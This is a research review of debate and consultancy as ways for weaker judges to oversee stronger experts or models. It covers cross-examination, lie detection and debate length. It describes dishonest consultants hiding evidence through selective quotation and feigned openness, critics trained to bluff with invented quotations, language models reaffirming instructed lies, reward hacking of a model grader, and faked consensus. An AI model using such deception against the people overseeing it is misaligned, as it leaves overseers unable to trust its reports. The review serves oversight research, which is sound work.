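The judge's explanation of the 30% credence probably helped more than any of the questions. The judge hadn't noticed their own misreading and so couldn't have asked about it, but explaining the low credence let the honest debater correct it. The honest debater had quoted clearly and could hardly have foreseen the misreading, so the redundancy argument failed here.

The value of the range request is less certain. The passage arrived only in the last round, alongside the honest debater's quotation about the planted invoice, and the judge's closing comment doesn't mention the invoice. The honest debater might also have supplied that quotation without a prompt.

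### The same question without an opponent

A different judge questioned a human consultant who was arguing for the incorrect answer. This session took eleven rounds, while the debate took three, and the judge ended by giving the correct answer a 40% probability.

The consultant relied on the line about disturbances near the United States. After four speeches the judge was still at 50% and asked what a dishonest debater would cite to support the scapegoat answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and said it would be weak evidence. It left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' complaint, only a few lines after the arrest in the story, that they had been framed.

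The question brought out a relevant fact but lowered the judge's credence in the correct answer to 30%. The consultant had chosen a piece of evidence that looked weak by itself, and its willingness to provide any evidence may have made it seem trustworthy.

The judge next asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500. The feedback notes recommend this tactic, but neither extract had anything to do with the Cubans. The judge then demanded Pashkov's own thoughts about his motives, and the consultant returned to the same remark about disturbances. This demand put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the best evidence of Pashkov's motive was what he did with the invoice.

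By the end of the consultancy, the judge had seen most of the relevant facts. The consultant had mentioned the theft of the invoice in unmarked text while describing the sale, and had later disclosed the arrest. But the judge hadn't seen that Pashkov planted the invoice, which connects the theft to the arrest. In the debate, the honest side had a strong incentive to supply that fact. In the consultancy, the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, and said so in the final message, but didn't know where to look.

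In both sessions with GPT-4, the judge reached the correct answer, but for less convincing reasons. In the debate, the dishonest copy used the line about disturbances in all seven of its speeches, and the judge stopped at 65%, calling the argument circular. In the consultancy, GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and persuaded the judge to 99% after three speeches. Most of its quotations were about Pashkov's disguise and an escape he helped to arrange, and it never quoted the passage about planting the invoice.

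### A consultancy in which questioning worked

Michael and colleagues also published a consultancy in which a persistent judge found the correct answer, though they describe this outcome as atypical. In the story, "Muck Man", people whose bodies have been altered to live on other planets are called changelings. The judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming one. The dishonest consultant argued that it was superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

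The judge started with 55% confidence in the correct answer. In its first speech, the consultant quoted the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked how to tell that the fragment wasn't about efficient labour, and requested the surrounding text. Two speeches later, the consultant had supplied only the beginning of the sentence, and claimed that the whole paragraph was about changelings developing powers.

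Several of the judge's other questions helped the consultant. When the judge complained that there was no evidence of superhuman powers, the consultant quoted descriptions of changelings built to climb enormous trees and glide between them, and the judge's credence in the correct answer fell from 50% to 30%. It later fell to 25% after the consultant truthfully said that becoming a changeling was always voluntary and that people lived in settlements on the other planets.

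The judge recovered by returning to the fragment and asking for the text between it and a later quotation. The consultant then revealed a law that let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings, with each year of work replacing five years of their sentence. The judge asked for the remaining gaps by position number, in order of priority. The consultant quoted the beginning and end of the most important gap but left out the middle.

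The position numbers showed that words had been left out, and the judge demanded the complete text. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's credence in the correct answer had risen from 35% to 60% after the partial reply, and it rose to 90% after the complete text.

The judge then set out the rival story in full and asked for a response. The consultant answered by citing the main character's wish to study alien eggs and take revenge on a company. The judge pointed out that the question was about changelings in general, and ended the session at 90% after nine speeches from the consultant.

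This judge succeeded partly because the first quotation happened to come just before the decisive passage. Extending a quotation helps only if the speaker has quoted something near the missing evidence. The judge in "The Cool War" consultancy did not have this advantage, because the passage about planting the invoice is far from the passages about the sale and the arrest.

### How dishonest speakers protect themselves

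The simplest defence is to deny that any contrary evidence exists, but an honest consultant may give the same answer. In one of the randomly sampled sessions, GPT-4 was defending the correct answer when the judge ordered it to argue for the other one, and it replied that the story contained no evidence for that answer. The judge accepted this, remarking, "if you can lie then its all over", and finished with 99% confidence in the correct answer. However, the judge had no way to distinguish this denial from a dishonest one.

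Denial can also look suspicious, because judges know that the question writer included the wrong answer to tempt readers. The feedback notes therefore suggest that a dishonest consultant act compliant, especially when the judge wonders why the question would include an answer with no support. Admitting that some evidence is weak makes the consultant look open while protecting the stronger evidence, as happened with the Cubans' arrest. The notes warn judges not to trust a speaker just for engaging with their questions.

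A speaker can comply with part of a request by quoting selectively. The consultant in "Muck Man" filled most of the gaps but left out the words that mattered. Speakers can also answer the easiest questions first and run out of space before the hardest. A judge who asks four questions at once makes this easier, although ranking them by importance, as the "Muck Man" judge did, helps prevent it.

Dishonest speakers can also exploit the judge's stated doubts and visible credence. The consultant in "Muck Man" gave examples of superhuman powers only after the judge asked for them. In a debate, the honest side can use the same information, as it did in "The Cool War", but a dishonest consultant has no opponent who can do so.

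### When questions catch the honest side

A successful cross-examination can still produce the wrong verdict. In one debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the correct answer was that an officer named Perat trusts a woman named Evelyn because she has fooled him. The debater defending that answer lied about a separate event, claiming that another woman had shot Evelyn's father. The judge, who then gave the correct answer 75%, asked who had really killed him. The opponent argued from the text that Evelyn had, and the judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 33% and then to 1%.

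The judge was right about the shooting but concluded too much from it, since who fired the gun did not settle whether Perat trusted Evelyn. Michael and colleagues had not told judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In another debate, the honest side misread the story and placed stolen emeralds on the wrong planet. The opponent noticed, and the judge asked for an explanation. The honest debater admitted the error, but the judge gave the wrong answer a 90% probability, partly because they believed they had caught the debater lying. Questions meant to expose contradictions test a speaker's accuracy, which is an imperfect guide to whether the speaker's assigned answer is correct.

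### What went wrong in mistaken verdicts

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the percentages in the table don't add to 100. The labellers could consult the story and knew the correct answer, which makes a missed question or quotation look more obvious than it was at the time.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
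|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable | 74% | Not applicable |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge missed an argument or evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 0% | 21% | Not applicable | 26% |

The figures from Michael and colleagues come from only about 25 mistaken consultancies and 24 mistaken debates, all between people. The judge's failure to extract evidence is even more common in the mistaken consultancies where the consultant was dishonest. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, which implies roughly 19 deceptions, and the judge had failed to extract evidence in about 13 of them.

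Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes, so their percentages are more precise but harder to interpret as a test of human questioning. They combined the static and interactive versions of each procedure, so GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in about half of the consultancies. The three-round limit also left little time to follow up on an evasive reply. Either difference could help explain why their figure for failed extraction is 74% rather than closer to 52%.

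Khan and colleagues note that when questioning produces no contrary evidence, the judge has difficulty telling whether the consultant is honest and there is none, or dishonest and hiding it. More questions of the same kind may not settle this, especially if the consultant has learned to deny calmly that such evidence exists.

In debate, the honest side's poor use of evidence was the most common fault in both studies. Khan and colleagues often found that the story contained a quotation that would have proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the honest debater never used it. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of looking for new ones. The honest side failed to address the judge's questions in only 5% of the debates that were judged wrongly, although about half of all debates had no questions. This suggests that honest debaters usually tried to answer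 but didn't find the right text.

Better debaters should reduce the main cause of error in debate, because finding and using evidence is a skill that both the judge and the honest side want to improve. This effect is uncertain, though, because the dishonest debater would improve too. In consultancy, the main cause of error could get worse, since a more skilled dishonest consultant will be better at hiding evidence.

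### Why GPT-4 was a poor liar

In the 2023 study, judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest than when it was honest. There were only about 38 sessions of each kind, so chance could easily produce that gap. Dishonest human consultants misled judges far more often than dishonest GPT-4 consultants did, and that difference is much clearer.

Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's own arguments revealed when it was lying. It lied badly, and sometimes argued convincingly for the answer it was supposed to oppose. A judge who saw this had a strong sign that GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer. When the consultant was honest, there was no lie to catch, so the judge still had some doubt. The researchers attribute part of GPT-4's poor lying to training that rewards models for being helpful and honest.

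The feedback notes describe several ways judges exploited this. They asked GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, because the summary might reveal the correct answer. They asked directly about the other answer, or requested the text around a quotation. They also watched for speeches with few quotations, or with quotations that had little to do with the argument.

These methods failed in one of the randomly sampled sessions. GPT-4, the consultant, was arguing that a man never left his apartment building because he was locked in, when the correct answer was that he was afraid of radiation. When the judge asked for a summary, GPT-4 said that fear of radiation after a war had isolated the building. The judge moved to 99% on the correct answer but kept asking for more evidence. GPT-4 then repeatedly said that a broken lift was the immediate reason the man couldn't leave that day, which persuaded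 the judge to finish at 80% on the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues' models also often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers made concessions less common by choosing tempting wrong answers and revising the instructions. They also had a model write as many as 32 versions of each argument and a second model select the most persuasive. This helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones, and GPT-4-Turbo became less accurate as a judge.

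They plausibly suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones, and that generating many drafts gave the models a chance to find deceptive arguments that worked. In the final human trial, which used 16 drafts, dishonest consultants were the main cause of low accuracy in consultancy. GPT-4 therefore seems to have been bad at lying in mid-2023 because of how developers trained and prompted it, and its weakness then gives little reason to expect current models to reveal the truth under questioning.

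### Models that question models

A model can ask far more questions than a person has time for. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another about a factual claim. The examiner begins with a list of questions, reads the answers, and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. It then decides whether the claim is correct. The two models can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

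In one example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and who else is. The other model answers that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage. The examiner then asks about Hymenaeus and rejects the claim. In other examinations, the examiner breaks a claim into parts, rephrases the question, or asks for evidence.

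Cohen and colleagues tested this on up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, using models including GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By asking specific questions, the examiner caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims, depending on the dataset.

However, the models in these main tests were making mistakes and had no instruction to defend them. A model that wrongly names Hera may therefore answer the next question correctly, even if that contradicts its error. A dishonest debater is trying to win and has a reason to keep its answers consistent, so the 70% figure probably overstates how well the same questions would work in a debate.

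Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, studied models instructed to lie. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the correct answer when asked normally. When asked follow-up questions, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time. The rate rose above 90% when its instructions included examples of reasoning privately about how to lie. When asked "Did you just lie?", it never admitted to a lie of this kind.

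The researchers had more success with questions unrelated to the lie. They wrote 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether it ever feels good to lie. Some were meaningless or asked the model to choose randomly. After each suspicious statement, they asked every question, resetting the conversation between questions so that no answer could influence another. The resets resemble the rule that let debaters question copies of their opponents. A simple statistical model, trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then estimated from the pattern of replies whether the statement was a lie.

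This detector separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new factual questions. It was less reliable when a model lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a dog with health problems. In those cases, it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the factual questions did so only 53% of the time, because a model that lies for a particular purpose can still answer unrelated questions truthfully. A dishonest debater also lies for a particular purpose, so the weaker results are more relevant to debate.

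Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their lie detector could raise a false alarm when a model's instructions made it likely to lie later, even if it hadn't lied yet. Debaters on both sides often receive the same instructions to win, so the detector might flag the honest side as well. It would need testing on debates before a judge could rely on it.

Other researchers try to detect lies from a model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on getting a revealing reply. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used such a detector during training to send suspicious answers to a simulated, more careful grader. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from the trained model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% for the one with 405 billion. But when the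 detector had learned from a different kind of data, it flagged so many honest answers that it could become impractical. A debate judge using such a detector would need training examples of honest and dishonest arguments similar to those being judged.

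## Experiments on debate length and who sets it

Judges who decide when a debate ends sometimes end it before either side has answered the other. Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that their judges got wrong and noted which ones had ended too soon. In 25% of these debates, the judge had ruled after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the change. For the consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

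These percentages come from about 24 mistaken debates, so they represent roughly six early rulings and two sudden changes of mind. They also leave out the debates that judges got right, which probably include some easy ones that ended after one round. Without knowing how many did, we can't tell how risky an early ending is. But a judge who stops after one round has read two opening statements and no replies, which is a good reason to think it is risky.

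### A compulsory extra round

Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to hear at least one more round before deciding, both after the first round and after any change in which answer they prefer. They also suggest rewarding judges more for being right. Nobody has yet tested either remedy.

In their data, correcting all eight of those mistakes would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, which is the most the extra round could have achieved. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because many mistakes had more than one cause, and an honest debater who has overlooked the best quotation may overlook it again. Some judges might also have been right after one round and then switched to the wrong answer because of the second.

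The proposal also doesn't cover a judge whom a late lie makes more confident in the wrong answer. That judge hasn't changed sides, so the rule would allow them to stop after the second round. The rule works best for a judge who has just switched. The judge in the debate about "The Cool War" voluntarily did what the rule would require, continuing for another round after switching to the correct answer.

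Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to avoid early endings. Three was the fewest rounds that let a debater criticise the opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. None of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round. However, a fixed length doesn't prevent a judge from changing sides on the last speech, and Khan and colleagues did not compare their debates with ones whose length the judge chose.

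Comparing the long and short debates in Michael and colleagues' data wouldn't show the effect of another round either. Judges tend to continue when they are unsure, so the long debates are likely to be the hard ones. An experimenter has to set the length to measure that effect.

### Adding rounds to a debate over a hidden story

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with models as judges. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides. When it also judged, its accuracy in debate stayed roughly level as the rounds continued. Weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round. Model judges generally did best after one or two rounds.

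Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, but another of their measurements doesn't fit this very well. When GPT-4-Turbo estimated how persuasive each draft argument would be, its ratings of the dishonest side fell from round to round while its ratings of the honest side rose. The two findings are compatible if long transcripts mislead weak judges in particular, perhaps because those judges lose track of which points have been answered. Khan and colleagues also suspect that honest debaters would benefit more from later rounds if they were better at finding quotations.

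Judges of consultancies became more accurate with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but the gain in accuracy from the dishonest ones outweighed the loss from the honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge becomes less deferential as it asks more questions. That is plausible, but each extra round also added another speech from the consultant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the additional text. Model judges were right in only 54% of consultancies at the standard length of three rounds, which also left plenty of room to improve.

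Debates can have longer arguments or more rounds, and models and people may react differently to longer arguments. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured the longer ones. In a pilot with human judges, they compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all their batches, including the pilot, so argument length doesn't seem to have mattered greatly. They never varied the number of rounds for human judges.

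A second round can also make judging worse. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system for marking essays in which one model argues for an essay's strengths, another points out its weaknesses, and a judge assigns the score. Adding a second exchange sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. The paper suggests this is because longer debates become wordy, drift from the point and accumulate contradictions. In essay marking, no passage is hidden from the judge and neither model is assigned a false answer to defend, so this result is only a warning that extra argument can do harm.

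### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues instead tested the effect of removing speeches. In their full debates over programming and grid problems, the proposer and the critic both write rebuttals after the critic's opening. In the shorter version, the judge sees only the proposed solution and the critic's opening.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five tested pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. In those three, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no significant difference to overall performance. The whole benefit came from the critic's opening. The opening might contain a counterexample, such as an input that makes a program fail or a grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and a judge who can check it has little need for further argument.

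In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking about twice as often with rebuttals as without. But overall, verdicts were no more accurate with rebuttals. The critics in these pairings were no better than the judges at recognising a wrong solution, so the extra speeches gave the judges little useful information.

Elasky and colleagues measured only how well a judge labels finished solutions. They point out that rebuttals might still be valuable during training, when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts.

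### A rebuttal during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a grader's mistakes, without doing the task any better. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which the grader is a model. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and kept it unchanged throughout.

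They compared three formats. In the simplest, the model wrote a solution and the judge graded it. In the second, a copy of the model acted as a critic and attacked the solution before the judge graded it. The third added a rebuttal from the solution's author. The critic's reward was one minus the author's reward, so each gained only at the other's expense.

When trained without a critic, the model learned to persuade the ordinary judge to accept wrong answers, but training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts closely related to the truth for much longer. In preliminary runs with this judge, adding a rebuttal gave no further advantage.

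The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the rebuttal now helped. The judge's verdicts were most reliable with all three speeches, less reliable with two and least reliable with only the solution. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. A model trained under the weakened judge with a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained under the ordinary judge without a rebuttal.

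The transcripts suggest why the rebuttal improved the verdicts. Facing the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that its author had misread the problem. The judge often believed these bluffs when there was no rebuttal. The rebuttal did not make the debate more honest in tone, since the author had also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic, but it led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics.

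Length limits mattered in these experiments too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but they acknowledge that this can leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

### When an extra speech helps

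These results seem at first to conflict. More rounds hurt Khan and colleagues' weaker judges, helped Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' weakened judge, and made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges. The earlier DeepMind study of 2024 also found no significant change when it cut debates from three rounds to one.

Differences in what the added speech responds to explain much of the conflict. In the training study, the rebuttal was the author's only chance to deny a false accusation, and the judge was too weak to check the accusation on its own. Elasky and colleagues' critics rarely invented objections. They mostly erred by failing to object, and a rebuttal can do little to correct that. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides had had a chance to reply by the end of the second round, about when the weaker judges began to lose accuracy. Later rounds often repeated old quotations.

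This suggests giving each side one chance to answer a serious charge and being sceptical of later rounds. It also fits Michael and colleagues' proposal, in which the debaters would first reply to each other in a compulsory second round. But this explanation was found after the fact, and the studies differ in many other ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo was weak in a different sense from a newer model with its reasoning turned off. The training study also measured what a model learned over many debates, not just whether one more speech improved a verdict.

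Instead of choosing one length for every debate, a system can take a measurement after each round and use it to decide whether to continue. Nearly all the work on this is about cooperative multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The models are trying to reach a shared answer, and none of them is assigned a false answer to defend.

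### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (May 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses by taking one observation at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Here the hypotheses are that the models have converged, so the debate can stop, and that they haven't, so another round is justified.

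After each round, a judge model reads the latest answers and gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree. Earlier trial debates show how often each score occurs when the models have converged, written *f*₁(*s*), and when they haven't, written *f*₀(*s*). The test adds up the evidence from every round so far:

Λ = sum over rounds of ln[*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*)]

A positive total favours convergence. Let α be the tolerated chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and β the tolerated chance of missing it. The debate continues only while

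ln[β / (1 − α)] < Λ < ln[(1 − β) / α]

If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are −2.94 and +2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, the test stops when the scores are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. In the paper's worked example, a score of 0.85 contributes 4.71 and ends the debate after one round. A score of 0.20 contributes −3.93 and also ends it, but the conclusion is that the models aren't converging. With the same curves, a score of 0.65 contributes about 1.50, so two in a row would be just enough to stop.

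Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates, provided the observations are independent. Rounds of a debate aren't independent, because the models have read the earlier rounds. In simulations, a fairly strong correlation between rounds raised the error rates to about 7%, so this problem alone doesn't rule out using the test.

A bigger problem is that the score may not be informative. The paper tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters, allowing up to eight rounds. It set the two curves using trial debates that had ended in right and wrong answers, so the test in effect checked for signs that the debaters were converging on the right answer.

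On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the scores averaged 0.85 when the final answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong. The test stopped the debate after 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97.0% accuracy, against 99.0% for five fixed rounds. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, the models agreed just as firmly when they were wrong, and the scores averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. Because the scores did not separate the two cases, the debate ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. Accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for five fixed rounds.

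A simple vote after one round did as well as any other method, scoring 99.0% on the arithmetic questions and 94.4% on the general knowledge questions. None of the differences was statistically significant. Debate could do little to improve these models' accuracy on such questions, so the experiment tests whether the rule can detect a useless signal better than it tests whether the rule sets a good debate length.

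### Separating the decision to stop from the verdict

A judge who ends a debate must decide both when to stop and which answer is right. In *Meta-Moderator* (August 2026), Hu, Wan and colleagues trained a moderator model to make both decisions, then tested them separately. After each round, the moderator either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer. Training rewarded it for giving a correct final answer, for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, and for continuing when none did.

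In the main test of the separate skills, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, debated for up to five rounds. One variant used the trained moderator only to give the answer, always after three rounds. Two others used it only to decide when to stop. In one of these, the answer came from a majority vote, and in the other, from an untrained model judge.

| Who stops the debate and who rules | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
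|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator does both | 79.8% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
| Fixed at three rounds; trained moderator rules | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Trained moderator stops; majority vote rules | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Trained moderator stops; untrained judge rules | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% |
| Trained moderator does both | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |

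AMC and MATH500 contain competition mathematics, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The moderator that did both jobs had the best score on every test, although it tied for first on AMC, which has only 83 problems. Neither skill was enough alone, and on StrategyQA, making the trained moderator wait until the third round lowered its score by ten points. It may have learned to recognise when it could rule well, which would help little if it could not choose when to stop.

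Most of the improvement came from better rulings. With the untrained moderator, the right answer appeared among the debaters' answers 1,404 times across the five tests, and the moderator ruled wrongly in 185 of those cases. With the trained moderator, the right answer appeared 1,362 times, and the moderator ruled wrongly in 45. The trained moderator also used fewer rounds than the untrained one, which often continued almost to the limit. Stopping earlier may explain why the right answer appeared slightly less often.

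If a judge who controls a debate's length does better than one who doesn't, the difference may come from how the judge rules on the transcript rather than from its length.

### A short fixed length against adaptive rules

In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues compared adaptive stopping with simply stopping early. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions from five tests. In every round after the first, each copy read the answers of two randomly chosen others and revised its own.

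One adaptive rule ended the debate when the majority answer had stayed the same through two updates in a row. A stricter rule also required that the copies disagree little and have mostly stopped changing their answers.

| When the debate stopped | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always after round 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |
| When the majority answer was stable | 76.13% | 13,820 |
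| When the majority was stable and disagreement was low | 77.20% | 18,600 |
| Always after round 14 | 76.87% | 57,380 |

The short fixed debate matched the adaptive rules' accuracy in fewer rounds. The design made the difference in length almost certain, because both adaptive rules needed two stable updates and so could not stop before round three. Continuing past round three on the unsettled questions brought no visible gain in accuracy, which is the more informative finding.

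Wang and colleagues found similar results with three other models. One of them, the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, was more accurate at round three than at round 14 on all three of its tests. The clearest exception was GPT-4.1 on the arithmetic problems, where accuracy was 91.3% when the debate stopped at round three and 96.0% when it ran in full. A short fixed length is therefore a strong baseline, but the right length depends on the model and the task.

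### When one side gains by disagreeing

Most of these adaptive rules treat agreement as a sign that the debate can end. That can be reasonable when every debater's goal is to find the right answer. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions. Their accuracy and their rate of unanimous agreement both rose until about the fourth round, then levelled off.

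In an adversarial debate, a debater who agrees with its opponent loses. If both sides play to win, they will still disagree after ten rounds, however clear the evidence is, so a debate that ends only when they agree will run to the maximum length. If one side does concede, it may be because its developers trained it to be agreeable, and further training can remove that tendency.

In Kenton and colleagues' training study, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but received more reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A rule that ended debates when the debaters agreed would therefore have stopped many debates at the start of training and hardly any at the end, even though the solutions had not become worse. In preliminary runs that allowed a draw, debate did no better than training without a critic.

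Agreement can still be informative when the critic has no reason to withhold it. Elasky and colleagues let their critic choose its position and didn't train it to win, so its agreement was some evidence that a solution was correct. Rewarding the critic for disagreeing would weaken that evidence. Wald's test is also vulnerable to false agreement, because a dishonest model could imitate consensus to end a debate early. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* acknowledges this risk but doesn't test it.

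The training signal in *Meta-Moderator* wouldn't work either for debates in which an experimenter assigns the two sides opposite answers. It rewards stopping as soon as any debater has the right answer. In these debates one side has it from the beginning, so the signal would teach the moderator to end every debate immediately.

A stopping rule for adversarial debate would have to depend on the judge's view instead. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, tried something close to this in cooperative debates. If the debaters don't all agree after the first round, GPT-5-mini scores the quality of their arguments, then scores them again after a second round. If the same answer scores highest both times, the debate ends with that answer. Otherwise, a majority vote decides the answer.

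This resembles the extra round that Michael and colleagues proposed, because the judge's first preference counts only if it is unchanged after a second round. It did best with small debating models. Three copies of Phi-4-mini, for example, reached 67.2% on MMLU, more than under any of the rules based on voting or agreement. But the judge, GPT-5-mini, was much stronger than those debaters and may have recognised the right answers, whereas in scalable oversight the judge is weaker than the debaters. A stable preference is also less reassuring when one debater is trying to make the judge settle on a wrong answer.

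### The missing comparison

Nobody has run the same adversarial debates with both judge-chosen and fixed lengths. Michael and colleagues let the judge choose the length of every debate, whereas Khan and colleagues used fixed lengths. Researchers have compared the adaptive systems with fixed lengths only in cooperative debates.

A good experiment would use the same questions, debaters and judges throughout, and give the judge the same freedom to ask questions in every debate. It would randomly assign each debate to have either a fixed length or a length chosen by the judge. Each fixed-length debate could match the length of a debate in the other group, so that both groups averaged the same number of rounds. Any difference in accuracy would then come from who set the length, not from how much argument the judges heard. A third group could test the compulsory extra round.

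Experimenters would need to choose carefully what to tell the debaters about when the debate will end, because not knowing is supposed to discourage them from lying in the late rounds. Cutting finished transcripts at different points would show what the judge gains from each round, but it wouldn't show whether debaters behave differently when they don't know which round is last.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Even if the extra round corrected every premature ending that Michael and colleagues found, raising accuracy from 84% to about 90%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require around 600 debates in each group. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about six months. With current models as debaters, it would be easy to collect enough transcripts, and the human judges would do most of the work.

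## What interaction costs

A judge who questions the debaters has to read their replies, decide whether the replies are adequate and write the next question. Michael and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much of this work their judges did. Because all of their judges could ask questions, the figures can't show how much less work a judge would have done without asking any.

### Effort and information

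Human debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies after 4.0. The amount of reading differed less, because two debaters together wrote 1,319 characters a round and a consultant wrote 1,004. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The judge takes a turn before the first round and after each one, which makes 3.7 turns in a debate and 5.0 in a consultancy. Including the experts' speeches, both formats take about nine turns, so debate saves work for the judge but not for the group as a whole.

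Judges learned much more from a round of human debate than from a round of human consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that judges' credence in the correct answer rose by 0.09 bits a round in debates and 0.01 in consultancies, on a scale where going from 50% to certainty is a gain of one bit.

For human debate, these figures account for the average score. A judge who starts at 50% has a score of −1. Over 2.7 rounds the judge gains 2.7 × 0.09 bits and pays 2.7 turn penalties of 0.05, because even starting the first round counts as continuing:

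−1 + 0.243 − 0.135 = −0.892

The reported average is −0.89. The same calculation for human consultancy gives −1.16, but the reported average is −1.24, a difference too large to come from rounding. This may be because the researchers calculated a rate for each session and then averaged them, which would give a short, successful consultancy as much weight as a long one that misled the judge.

| Setting | Bits gained per round | Average penalty | Average score | Score with the penalty added back |
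|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.89 | −0.76 |
| Human consultancy | 0.01 | 0.20 | −1.24 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4 debate | 0.00 | 0.19 | −1.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.01 | 0.21 | −1.16 | −0.95 |

Michael and colleagues point out that in every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by "flipping a coin at the beginning", meaning giving each answer 50% and stopping at once, which always scores −1. Yet judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time, much better than chance.

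The turn penalty is part of the explanation. A perfectly calibrated judge who reported 74% every time, and was right 74% of the time, would average −0.83. Four penalties would lower that to −1.03, slightly worse than the coin flip.

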